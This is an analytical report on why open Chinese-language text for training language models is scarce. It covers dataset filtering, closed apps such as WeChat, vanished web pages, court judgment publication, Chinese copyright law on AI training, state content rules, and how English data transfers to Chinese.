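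For the second version, the team had a Qwen model rate a million randomly chosen documents from the pool for educational value, on a scale of 0 to 5. Rating every document this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to score the rest.

They discarded every document that scored below 3, which left only 17.5% of the pool. Just over half of the pool scored below 2, and another 30.8% scored between 2 and 3. Only 1.5% reached 4.

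The team removed duplicates using MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing them in full. Where the overlap was above 70%, they kept a single copy. They don't report how many documents this removed.

Working backwards, 180 million surviving documents at 17.5% imply a pool of at least a billion, and more if there were many duplicates.

Yu and his co-authors take the low scores as confirmation that good data is rare in open Chinese corpora, but the scores are a narrow measure of quality. A lively novel or an accurate news report may have little "educational value" and could still teach a model a great deal about Chinese. The 17.5% figure is also not obviously worse than the equivalent for English. It falls within the 10% to 40% that Epoch AI considered usable, a range that came mostly from work on English web text. However, it was measured after an earlier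 round of cleaning, which makes it somewhat worse than it sounds. A fair test would run the same scorer, or two carefully matched ones, over Chinese and English pages from the same crawl.

### Does the filtering help?

The OpenCSG team tested the first version by training two small models from scratch, each with about 2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on the filtered data and the other on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered pool. They then tested both models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese.

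The model trained on filtered data scored clearly higher. Its scores jumped after about 45,000 training steps, or roughly 47 billion tokens. Both models were still weak, with no score above 40% on a test where guessing gets about 25%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 93.1% on C-Eval before any post-training. The experiment is decent evidence that a small model with a small training budget learns more exam knowledge from filtered Chinese text than from unfiltered text. But with only one run per model and a sudden late jump in scores, it can't show how large the benefit is or whether it would last in a model trained on trillions of tokens. The team had not tested the second version, though they were "sure" it would do better.

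The team also wanted to generate synthetic textbooks and needed real passages as starting points. They rejected web text from their own pool because much of it was advertising or contained little knowledge. Instead, they used 5.6 million entries from Baidu's online encyclopedia, along with technical blogs and answers from the question site Zhihu.

### A shortage of text or of good text?

Common Crawl probably contains well over the 0.42 trillion tokens of good Chinese text in the second version of OpenCSG's dataset, even allowing for that dataset's strict selection. Epoch AI estimates that the whole archive holds 130 trillion tokens. If 4.8% of those are Chinese, that makes 6.2 trillion, and keeping the best 10% to 40% would leave between 0.6 and 2.5 trillion. Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl has 18 trillion tokens of good non-English text. Chinese accounts for about 9% of the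 non-English pages, which would give 1.6 trillion tokens.

Part of the shortage in open corpora therefore comes from too little processing, which more Chinese websites would not fix. Whoever pays for the processing has little reason to give the result away. Li and colleagues similarly blame the gap between Chinese and foreign open datasets on high costs and an immature open-source culture. They add that the Chinese datasets draw on few sources and are rarely updated. Companies are often unsure who owns the text they have collected, so they keep it for themselves.

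Better processing can't recover text that was never on the open web, a gap that worries Tsinghua computer scientist Sun Maosong. In a Guangming Daily article, he and Kong Cunliang argue that Chinese corpora contain little text from encyclopedias, scholarly books, journals and dictionaries.

Material of this kind would add little to the token totals. A million scholarly books of 200,000 characters each come to 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14 trillion estimated above. Educating Silicon estimates that all the world's academic articles, in every language, come to about 1 trillion tokens.

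The case for them has to rest on what they contain. The experiments that made Epoch AI raise its estimate count against them, since well-filtered web text did better than edited collections. But the experiments compared general performance, mostly in English, and much English scholarship is on the web in some form. They don't show that a model can do without a reference work when the web has no substitute for it. If the only good account of a Song dynasty tax or a Hokkien verb is in a printed dictionary, filtering more web pages won't produce it. Sun and Kong's complaint is strongest for such specialised knowledge, and much weaker as an explanation of why a Chinese model might lag in general ability.

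## Why is much Chinese text out of developers' reach?

Much of what people write in Chinese goes into apps that outside crawlers cannot read. Other text has disappeared from the web, or sits in government and company databases that few outsiders can use. English-language sites have also been shutting out AI developers, but far more English text is still publicly available.

### Writing inside apps

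A crawler finds text by downloading a page, following its links to other pages, and repeating the process. This works on an open website because the server sends pages to anyone who requests them. An app's server usually sends posts only to logged-in users, and sometimes only to the writer's friends, so a crawler has no public address from which to download them.

WeChat, owned by the internet company Tencent, has official accounts, where bloggers and companies publish articles for anyone who follows them. Unlike private WeChat messages, which nobody would expect a crawler to reach, these articles are meant for the public. In English, many of them would be on a blog or a company's website.

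In October 2021 Google and Bing briefly listed some WeChat articles. Deng reported in the South China Morning Post that Tencent blamed a "loophole" in the accounts' robots.txt instructions to crawlers and said it had fixed the problem. So the articles are already close to ordinary web pages, and Tencent chooses to keep them out of most search engines. Before then, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent Blames WeChat Access for Search Engines on Loophole*, people could find them only through WeChat's own search or Sogou, a small search engine that Tencent controlled. Baidu couldn't show them even during the lapse. Reuters' *'Loophole' allowed WeChat searches on Google, Bing* (2021) mentions speculation that Tencent was obeying the Chinese authorities, who had been pressing the big platforms to open up.

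These platforms are enormous. WeChat and its mainland version, Weixin, had a combined 1.45 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, and Tencent's older messaging service QQ had 533 million, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). China had 1.125 billion internet users in December 2025, according to official statistics in CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). Of these, 1.094 billion used messaging apps and 1.074 billion watched short videos, like those on ByteDance's Douyin. They spent 9.43 billion more hours on short video than in the previous December, a 14.1% rise, which implies a total of about 76 billion hours that month, or some 70 hours per user. Much of the language in those videos is speech, which developers would have to transcribe before a language model could learn from it as text.

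Epoch AI estimates that closed platforms worldwide hold a quadrillion tokens. Chinese speakers are about 17% of people online, so if they write 17% of that text, they account for 170 trillion tokens. The Chinese pages of the open web hold about 24 trillion before filtering (4.8% of 510 trillion). The 170 trillion figure is a rough guess because it assumes that people everywhere write the same amount. That assumption is poor for web pages but more reasonable for apps, which nearly everyone online in China uses. Much of this text would be of little use to a model, though, because people mostly use these apps to chat.

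### Who gains from closed platforms

Tencent and ByteDance both develop their own models. Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, wrote in 2024 that they can rely on data from their own social networks for AI training, while small start-ups have more trouble getting data. This is an outside judgment, and Sinolytics doesn't quote either company on whether it trains on users' posts, or on which ones.

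The Next Web reports that the closed platforms leave AI labs to train on lower-quality sources. This is plausible for official-account articles but less so for other posts, because Epoch AI judged platform text to be often low in quality. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also built leading Chinese models without owning a social network, which suggests that access to platform posts isn't decisive. The posts may matter more for slang, dialect and recent events, where encyclopedias and textbooks can't replace them.

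### Pages that have vanished

In May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan published an essay on WeChat called "The Chinese Internet is Collapsing". He Jiayan had searched Baidu for pages about Alibaba's Jack Ma from 22 May 1998 to 22 May 2005. Baidu returned one result, which was actually an article from 2021. Google and Bing returned slightly more, but fewer than ten. Searches for other entrepreneurs and for pop stars produced similarly few results. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese media, translated part of the essay. WeChat had removed the original by the day after publication.

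In *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (2024), the New York Times columnist Li Yuan repeats some of the searches. She reports three results for Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, and none for Jack Ma or Xi Jinping, who governed two large provinces during the period. A search for the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, limited to the following year, gave nine pages of about ten headlines each. Most came from central government sites or the state broadcaster, though many Chinese newspapers and magazines had sent reporters to cover it.

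These tests are good evidence that old pages are hard to find, but weaker evidence that the pages no longer exist, because they rely on the search engine dating pages correctly, and Baidu misdated its only result. He Jiayan's claim that more than 99.9999% of the content on most old sites has gone is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Still, the essay lists sites that have closed or lost everything posted before a certain date, including the Tianya forum, Sina's blogs and Baidu's Tieba.

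Part of this loss would have happened anywhere, because storing old pages costs money and brings in little, and blogs and personal sites went out of fashion. The introduction to another translation of the essay, *The “Accelerating Collapse” of a country Internet*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages online in 2013 are no longer available. Pages also disappear in China for political reasons. Yuan explains that a platform can get into trouble over an old post, so it has an incentive to delete too much and keep no archive. Users also hide their own posts because nationalists search through them for something to denounce.

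Yuan also writes that the Chinese internet is shrinking, from 5.3 million websites in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023. The article calls this a drop of more than a third, but it is about a quarter. The number has since partly recovered, with CNNIC giving 3.88 million for 2023, 4.46 million for 2024 and 4.38 million for 2025. The number of web pages rose every year, from 335 billion in 2021 to 419.8 billion in 2025.

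The page count comes from Baidu and doesn't measure usable text. It is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's entire index, 250 billion pages, so the two must have been counted differently. But if Baidu's method has stayed the same, the Chinese web as a whole is growing. The early pages were probably a small part of it, and losing them matters more for what a model can learn about those years than for the total number of tokens.

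### The court judgments

The Supreme People's Court set up the public website China Judgments Online in 2013. Courts had to upload most of their rulings within a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to cut back access to court rulings*. The site made a huge body of edited, factual Chinese prose free to read.

Uploads then fell sharply. HotAir gives 23 million rulings for 2020 and 3 million for 2023 but cites no source. The 2020 figure also appears in an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It probably comes from He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, whose count appears in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023). The court published its own figures in a December 2023 statement, which Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of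 effective judgments* (2023) translates. The table gives both series in millions.

| Year | Supreme People's Court | He Haibo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 | 19 to 23 a year, 2018–2020 |
| 2021 | 14.9 | 16.68 |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 8.93 |
| 2023 | 5.11 (to 22 December) | no figure |

The 23 million figure is therefore the top of He Haibo's range, and the court's number for 2020 is lower. The 3 million figure is probably wrong, or covers only part of the year. Uploads still fell by 73% on the court's figures.

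The court said it made the cut because the site was hard to search, the judgments exposed private details, and companies were crawling them in bulk. It complained that some firms had turned the crawled judgments into legal search, credit-checking and AI products without managing the data safely. Privacy can't explain everything, however. Administrative cases are often disputes between citizens and the government, and by He Haibo's count, courts published only 854 of the more than 670,000 concluded in 2022.

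Even at its best, the site was far from complete. *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes how a team from three American universities estimated the gaps. Each year, every division of a court numbers its cases in order. If *k* judgments are online and the highest case number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if four judgments are online and the highest case number is 80, the estimate is 80 + 80/4 − 1 = 99 cases, so about 4% are public. The team estimated that courts published 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases between 2013 and 2018. Where the team could check its estimates against court reports and internal statistics, the median error was below 10%.

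The court set up an internal database for its own staff, but the public site stayed open, so Sinolytics overstated the change when it wrote in 2024 that the authorities had limited access to court documents to judicial staff. Wu and Yang report that uploads have partly recovered since 2024, and the site's running total is consistent with this. The total was 143 million documents in mid-December 2023, 160 million on 7 January 2026 according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026), and more than 166 million in July 2026. After removals, the site gained about 8 million documents a year at first and about 12 million a year more recently.

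The lost judgments matter little for language models in general. Assuming an average of 2,000 characters per judgment, the 166 million judgments come to about 0.2 trillion tokens, half the size of OpenCSG's larger dataset. The drop between 2020 and 2023 would amount to less than 0.02 trillion tokens a year. Court prose is also repetitive, so a filter would remove much of it. The losses matter more to a company building a legal assistant, particularly in administrative law. Anyone who copied the site before 2021 has an advantage, because more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from it between 2020 and 2021.

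### Sites that turn crawlers away

Some text is on the open web, but its owners ask crawlers not to collect it. On 8 August 2024, Baidu changed the robots.txt file of its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, which has nearly 30 million entries, to exclude Google's and Bing's crawlers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content amid demand for data*. The question-and-answer site Zhihu reportedly went further that year by serving scrambled text to some outside crawlers.

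A robots.txt file signals a website owner's preferences, but the server doesn't enforce them, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system in which AI companies would pay for access to websites. Common Crawl obeys the file, so a university group that depends on it loses whatever the file forbids. A company with its own crawler can ignore the file, at some legal risk. Scrambled text works even against crawlers that ignore robots.txt.

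Neither method affects copies that others have already made. The OpenCSG team, for instance, used Baidu entries that amount to just under a fifth of the encyclopedia. Blocking mainly prevents others from keeping such a copy up to date, while Baidu still has the whole encyclopedia for its own models.

### Why owners don't pool their data

Government departments and companies hold a great deal of text that has never been on the web. Public health data, for example, was still highly restricted in 2024, according to Sinolytics.

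Often nobody is sure who owns the data. A hospital record, for example, contains a patient's history and a doctor's notes. The hospital keeps it in a private supplier's software and follows rules set by a health authority. The patient, the doctor, the supplier or the authority might object if the hospital gave the record to an AI developer. Li and colleagues found the same uncertainty among companies that had collected text for training.

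Liability also deters officials from releasing text. The court's statement describes people whom employers repeatedly turned down because they had brought labour lawsuits, couples who quarrelled over what a judgment revealed, and firms that struggled to get loans. The courts received the complaints, although other people profited from the data. That gives officials good reason to release less, even apart from what Chinese privacy law requires.

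Rivalry is probably another reason. Tencent would help its competitors by giving them WeChat articles, and Sinolytics reports that business interests and worries about intellectual property make companies reluctant to share. Departments don't compete for customers, but they may lose influence over other departments by sharing data those departments need.

Selling the data could solve this, but buyers and sellers have trouble agreeing on a price. A developer can't tell how much a collection will improve a model until it has trained on it, and a seller who hands over a full copy for testing has little left to sell. The value also depends on what the buyer already has, so a million medical articles are worth much less to a company that has crawled most of them.

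Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees removing these obstacles as China's top priority. Lu told Pierson and Wang that the shortage of useful data is one reason Chinese labs rely so heavily on distillation, or training on the output of stronger models. The 2028 plan also calls for government, business and universities to share their data.

Lu is probably right about data in general, but the case is less clear for Chinese text, because much of what the state and the platforms hold is surveillance footage, transaction records or video. OpenCSG's experience suggests that better processing of the open web could yield a lot of text without anyone's permission. Opening the separate stores would help most with specialised material, such as medical records, that the web doesn't contain.

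### English-language platforms are closing too

Closed platforms also exist outside China, where Facebook posts and private messages are no easier to crawl than WeChat. *terms.txt* recounts that between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost none to more than 5% of the tokens in major web corpora, and to more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used corpus of mostly English web text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that by August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's.

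English started with much more text, however. Common Crawl has about nine times as many English pages as Chinese ones. Most of the recent blocks also stop only future crawling, so older copies remain in circulation. Compared with English, a larger share of public Chinese writing, especially official-account articles, seems to have moved into apps before anyone could crawl it.

The other difference is political deletion. When a Chinese platform deletes years of posts to avoid trouble with the censors and keeps no archive, later developers can get them only from copies made elsewhere, such as those in the Internet Archive. A news site that blocks crawlers still has its archive and can sell access to it, and some Western outlets already let in a single AI company's crawler under a licence.

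## What does Chinese law let developers train on?

No Chinese statute settles whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. One court has reasoned that developers often may, but its case concerned pictures of a superhero rather than text. Regulators are still working on a rule. Separate rules prohibit training on text that the state considers unlawful or harmful, whoever owns it.

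The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. According to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Measures require companies that offer such services to use data and base models from lawful sources, in pretraining and later tuning, and not to infringe anyone's intellectual property.

The term "lawful source" can be unclear. A novel from a pirate site plainly doesn't qualify. If a developer downloads an essay from the author's public blog, the source is lawful, but whether the developer's copy is lawful depends on copyright law.

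### Copyright law has no exception for training

Unlike the European Union and Japan, China has no general exception for text and data mining, which is the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of text. Long and colleagues warn developers not to assume that training is exempt.

Article 24 of China's Copyright Law lists twelve kinds of fair use, such as private study, quotation and news reporting. A listed use must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. None of the twelve fits well when a company trains a chatbot on novels. The exception for research, for instance, allows only a small number of copies.

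Courts have sometimes interpreted the list broadly. One allowed a film poster to include old cartoon characters because they evoked the 1980s. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told judges that they could weigh factors similar to those in American fair use law when innovation required it. But in a 2013 case about a book by the novelist Mian Mian, the Beijing High Court held that Google's scanning of the whole book was not fair use, although showing snippets in search results was. That precedent is unfavorable to developers who want to copy whole books into a training set.

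The government could fix this without a new statute. Since 2020 the list has ended with "other circumstances" set out in laws and administrative regulations, so a training exception could go into the regulations that implement the Copyright Law. Those regulations have been under revision for years. *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), the annual work plan for intellectual property, calls for speeding up the revision and puts the Communist Party's propaganda department and the Ministry of Justice in charge of it.

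### What the courts have decided

The most important case is about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Shanghai company with exclusive rights to the character's image sued an AI platform in the Hangzhou Internet Court in February 2024. According to *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (Lou, 2025), users uploaded Ultraman pictures to the platform and used them to train a LoRA model, a small add-on that makes a large image model draw in a particular style. They could then publish the add-on for others to use.

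In September 2024 the court held the platform liable and awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. According to Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI*, the platform was liable for contributing to its users' infringement. But the court reasoned that training itself may be fair use unless there is evidence that the AI is meant to reproduce the work's original expression, has affected the work's normal use, or has unreasonably harmed the owner. It therefore refused to order the deletion of the Ultraman data, according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

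This is good news for developers, but I'd-rather-not-rely-on-it law.

The platform had not invoked Article 24, so the court raised fair use on its own initiative. The Shanghai company then appealed only on unfair competition, and the higher court dismissed the appeal that December without ruling on fair use. The case also concerned small add-ons that users trained on pictures, which is very different from a company pretraining on millions of books. Lou searched a large legal database and found no other published Chinese judgment that discussed fair use for AI at any length.

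Other cases do little to clarify the law on training. The Guangzhou Internet Court also ruled on Ultraman pictures in 2024, but the platform in that case used another company's image generator and had not trained a model itself. In November 2023, several painters sued in the Beijing Internet Court over the training of Trik, an image model, and the case was still pending in 2025. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* reports that the internet courts lost jurisdiction over online copyright disputes in November 2025. New cases will therefore mostly go to other courts, and the Hangzhou court may never develop its reasoning further.

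On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. They contain no rule on whether training is fair use, but under them, if an author sues over a model's output and the developer denies infringement, the court should order the developer to produce the sources of its training data and its training records. The Chinese text, in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, adds that if a party withholds evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of it. This helps an author whose chapter turns up in a chatbot's answer much more than one whose book was used in training but is never reproduced, because the second author may have no reason to suspect anything.

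### Scanning books in the United States

The Next Web contrasts China's position with Project Panama, in which the American developer Anthropic bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed them. Authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on the books was fair use. He held that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not.

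Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies. Lou puts the payment at $3,000 per work, which implies about 500,000 works. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other American courts. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge gave more weight to the possibility that AI-written books could flood the market and hurt authors. Still, the earlier ruling covers every step from buying a book to training on it, which no Chinese judgment does, and in the 2013 Google decision a Chinese court ruled against scanning. The American reasoning doesn't depend on a book's language, so an American company that buys and scans Chinese novels in California may be on firmer legal ground than a Chinese company that does the same in Beijing.

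### Does the Huaxia notice have legal force?

Huaxia Publishing House recently published a new translation with a warning that forbids AI training on the book and threatens legal action. The warning alone probably changes little. Whether training on the book infringes copyright doesn't depend on a notice. If the training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the publisher's permission, and a printed warning can't take that right away.

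European law, by contrast, allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. Chinese law has opt-outs only for particular uses. Newspapers, for example, may reprint one another's articles on current affairs unless the author has declared otherwise. Chinese law has no exception for AI training, so it has no opt-out for that use.

The notice is also unlikely to work as a contract. Someone who buys a novel in a shop hasn't agreed to the terms on its copyright page, and a developer who gets the text from a third party has no agreement with Huaxia.

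The notice could expose developers to higher damages, because it makes it harder for them to claim ignorance, and Chinese courts can multiply the damages for deliberate and serious infringement. It may also matter to regulators. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee (2024), bars developers from collecting material that others have clearly marked as off limits. Its examples include web pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers. They don't include printed notices, but a printed notice seems to qualify as a clear mark.

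### Personal information and competitors' websites

Much web text contains personal information, such as names, jobs and illnesses. Under the Supreme People's Court's September guidance, training on information that people have published themselves, or that someone else has lawfully made public, generally doesn't infringe their rights, according to Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes*. The use must stay within a reasonable scope, and the person must not have expressly objected. If the effect on the person is significant, the developer needs consent.

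So a signed restaurant review is probably safe to use, while a forum post about the writer's HIV treatment may not be, even though both are public. An individual's objection also carries weight that Huaxia's notice doesn't, because the guidance makes such objections part of the test. But few people will know which developer to send an objection to.

A platform may have a claim against a developer who scrapes its site, or copies the content automatically, even if the platform doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. Long and colleagues explain that scraping can be lawful, but may be unfair competition if the scraper builds a substantial substitute for the platform's service or harms the platform's commercial interests. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court published its first set of model cases on data rights. According to Mondaq's *最高法院がデータ権益保護の指導事例を初公開*, courts also consider whether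 the scraper broke commercial ethics and whether its conduct holds back technical progress.

If a start-up copied articles from WeChat's official accounts to train a chatbot, the bloggers could sue for copyright infringement. Tencent could also sue for unfair competition, particularly if people began asking the chatbot instead of searching WeChat. Tencent might still have a claim even if every blogger gave permission or copyright law made an exception for training. Such an exception would therefore open up much less of the text inside apps than developers might hope.

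### The fair-use sentence in the dataset plan

In April 2026 the National Data Administration seemed ready to take a position on copyright. In Item 15 of its draft dataset plan, it promised to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" (CSET's translation) while protecting lawful rights. It also proposed a flexible system of regulation for the training stage.

The final plan in June probably dropped the fair-use promise. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) links the weaker text to the authorities' struggle over intellectual property in AI data, and the fair-use sentence was the draft's boldest statement on that subject. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) describes only a commitment to refine the rules on using data for training. A smaller clue is that the heading of the draft's item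 15 referred to systems for "data rights and interests", while 证券时报's *国家数据局：探索面向人工智能发展的数据相关制度*, a financial newspaper's report on the final plan, has only "data-related systems". This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show what happened to the sentence on flexible regulation.

The idea still appears in another agency's plan. On 7 September, the same day as the court's guidance, the National Copyright Administration released its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to CADE Project's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules*. The plan aims to "promote the establishment of a fair use system for AI training data", as translated in National Law Review's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan for Copyright Work Calls for AI Training Data*. It doesn't specify the system's conditions or scope. The data agency has no power to change copyright law, so perhaps it deferred to the copyright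 regulator.

The data agency has since returned to the subject from the side of contracts. IT之家's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制* sets out the twelve points of a draft that the agency published for comment on 26 November 2026. Two of them would help developers who buy data:

- If a contract doesn't mention what the data is for, the buyer may use it for training.
- If a developer has already built a model and the data turns out to have legal problems, the developer must answer for them but can still keep its rights in the model.

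Both points apply only within existing law, and the first also requires that the use infringe nobody's rights. The draft therefore makes buying data less risky but does not settle whether developers must buy it.

### Should developers have to pay?

The practical case for an exception is that developers could not ask every author for permission. Ma and colleagues cite the cost of contacting owners, the difficulty of identifying them, and the complexity of the licences. At one minute per document, clearing the rights to the 180 million documents in the larger OpenCSG dataset would take 3 million hours, or 1,500 people working for a year, and most owners would never reply.

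Lin wants an exemption from intellectual property rules as part of a broader approach that is "lenient on the way in, strict on the way out". Developers could train on a wide range of material, and regulators would concentrate on what the models produce. Politicians on both sides can also appeal to competition. Lou quotes Donald Trump saying in July 2025 that American companies can't be expected to pay for every article and book, because China doesn't.

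Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, disagrees. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) reports his argument that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use and that authors need stronger protection. His view matters beyond academia because he is also deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, which now has to design the exception.

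Paying publishers also benefits developers, because a fee gives publishers a reason to digitise their old books and hand over clean files. A copyright exception only lets developers copy text they can already get. Under the copyright plan, collective management organisations, which license works for many owners, are expected to license works for training corpora, but the plan has no details on how this would work.

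The price of licences is a problem. At $3,000 per work, the rate in the Anthropic settlement, a million Chinese books would cost $3 billion. That rate is probably far too high a guide to what training licences might cost, because Anthropic was paying to end a lawsuit over piracy, though Lou treats it as a signal of licence prices. At a hypothetical $50 a book, the same million would cost $50 million.

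The case for an exception seems strongest for ordinary web pages, where licensing is impractical, and weakest for books and journals, where one publisher can license thousands of works at once. That may change, because fair use becomes harder to defend as publishers sell more training licences. Lou points out that they can build a market for these licences and then argue that unpaid training damages it.

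### Text that the state rules out

Even text that a developer owns outright may be unusable in a public chatbot in China. The 2024 *Basic Security Requirements* document, which became the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the checks:

1. Before collecting from a source, the developer assesses its content. If more than 5% is unlawful or harmful, the developer must not collect from it.
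2. After collection, the developer checks again. If more than 5% of what came from the source is unlawful or harmful, none of it may go into training.
3. For the whole corpus, human reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must pass.
4. Software checks a random sample of at least a tenth of the corpus, using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% must pass.

The human check is strict despite its small sample. If 5% of a corpus were bad, a sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 bad ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. The check allows at most 160, so the corpus would pass only about once in 500 tries.

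The prohibited content includes pornography, incitement to violence and ethnic hatred, which developers elsewhere also try to remove. It also includes calls to overturn the socialist system and material that damages the country's image. The *Digital Rights Report* from the group Human Rights in China cites a July 2026 study that found China's technical standards for AI treat departures from Party-approved accounts as a security risk.

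The 5% rule can exclude a lot of good text because it applies to whole sources. If 6% of a forum's million posts break the rules, the developer also loses the other 940,000, unless it can treat each section of the forum as a separate source. Keyword filters remove more good text, since a list of banned terms will catch history textbooks along with political pamphlets.

It is hard to estimate how much Chinese text these rules remove. Mainland platforms delete much of the prohibited material themselves, so most of their text should pass. The rules probably remove a larger share of Chinese writing from Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas, which Common Crawl can reach more easily than much of the mainland web. If they removed a tenth of the 3 to 7 trillion tokens of good Chinese text estimated earlier, the loss would be much smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate.

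Developers mainly lose material on politics and recent history. If they have to drop a forum full of recipes, they can find recipes elsewhere, but most Chinese-language accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown are on sites that would fail the first check.

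## Do models suffer from having less Chinese text?

Having less Chinese text probably does little to weaken a large model's coding, science or reasoning, which it can learn mostly from English. It has more effect on the model's grasp of knowledge recorded only in Chinese. The shortage doesn't explain why American models are ahead, because Chinese developers can also train on the English web, and American developers have no more Chinese text than Chinese developers do.

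### How much of the training data is Chinese

In August 2025, NDA head Liu Liehong told a press conference that Chinese data now makes up more than 60% of the training data for most Chinese AI models, and up to 80% for some. TechNode, a technology news site, reported this, citing Xinhua, the state news agency.

A 60% Chinese share is hard to believe for the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so 60% would be about 20 trillion. If the open web holds 3 to 7 trillion tokens of good Chinese text, DeepSeek would have had to train on all of it three to seven times. *DeepSeek-V4* does not state the Chinese share, but it calls mathematics and code "core components" of the data and describes a new emphasis on long documents such as scientific papers.

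DeepSeek disclosed that its older V2 model was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. Chinese therefore made up at most about 53% of the data, or 4.3 trillion tokens.

Liu may have had smaller models in mind. A bank or hospital that adapts an existing model for its own staff uses mostly Chinese material, and these models could easily outnumber large ones. The percentage might also refer to documents instead of tokens, or to later stages of training.

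A model's tokenizer offers only a weak clue to how much Chinese its training data contained, because developers can build the tokenizer from a sample with a different mix of languages. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that Kimi K2's tokenizer used 42,000 different tokens to encode 2 megabytes of Chinese, an exceptionally high number, and that its efficiency in Chinese is consistent with training data rich in East Asian languages.

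Some developers outside China use far less text in languages other than English. Only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were non-English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model whose 2 trillion training tokens were 85% English and 10% Korean. Its developers counted on the model to apply in Korean what it had learned in English.

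### How English can stand in for Chinese

Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Suppose a model's training data includes many explanations in English of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but none in Chinese. The data still has enough ordinary Chinese for the model to learn that 沸点 appears in the same sorts of sentences as "boiling point", and 气压 in the same sorts as "air pressure". The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training tends to give words with similar uses similar lists, even across languages. What the model learned about pressure and boiling in English can then raise the probability of the right Chinese words. The model still needs enough Chinese text to learn the vocabulary and grammar and to link the two languages.

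The *ATLAS* study is the largest public attempt to measure this. Longpre and her colleagues carried out 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They fitted the results to this formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the effective amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. For a model's performance in Chinese, *D* includes all the Chinese text, plus the text in each other language multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 for English would mean that an English token helps as much as a Chinese one, and a negative weight would mean that English text makes the model worse at Chinese. Text counts for less each time it is repeated.

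To see how much one language helps another, the researchers compared models with 2 billion parameters. One model trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language, say Chinese. A second trained on a half-and-half mix of Chinese and English until it predicted Chinese equally well. The score is 2 minus the second model's total tokens divided by 42 billion:

- If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them Chinese, the score is 0. English made no difference.
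- If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, because English replaced some of the Chinese.
- If it needs more than 84 billion, the score is negative.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, but Longpre and colleagues give its effect on Chinese as an example of interference, meaning a negative score. The effect is probably modest. Pairs of languages with different scripts averaged −0.39. At that score, the bilingual model needs about 100 billion tokens, with 50 billion in the target language instead of 42 billion. Interference was also weaker in larger models.

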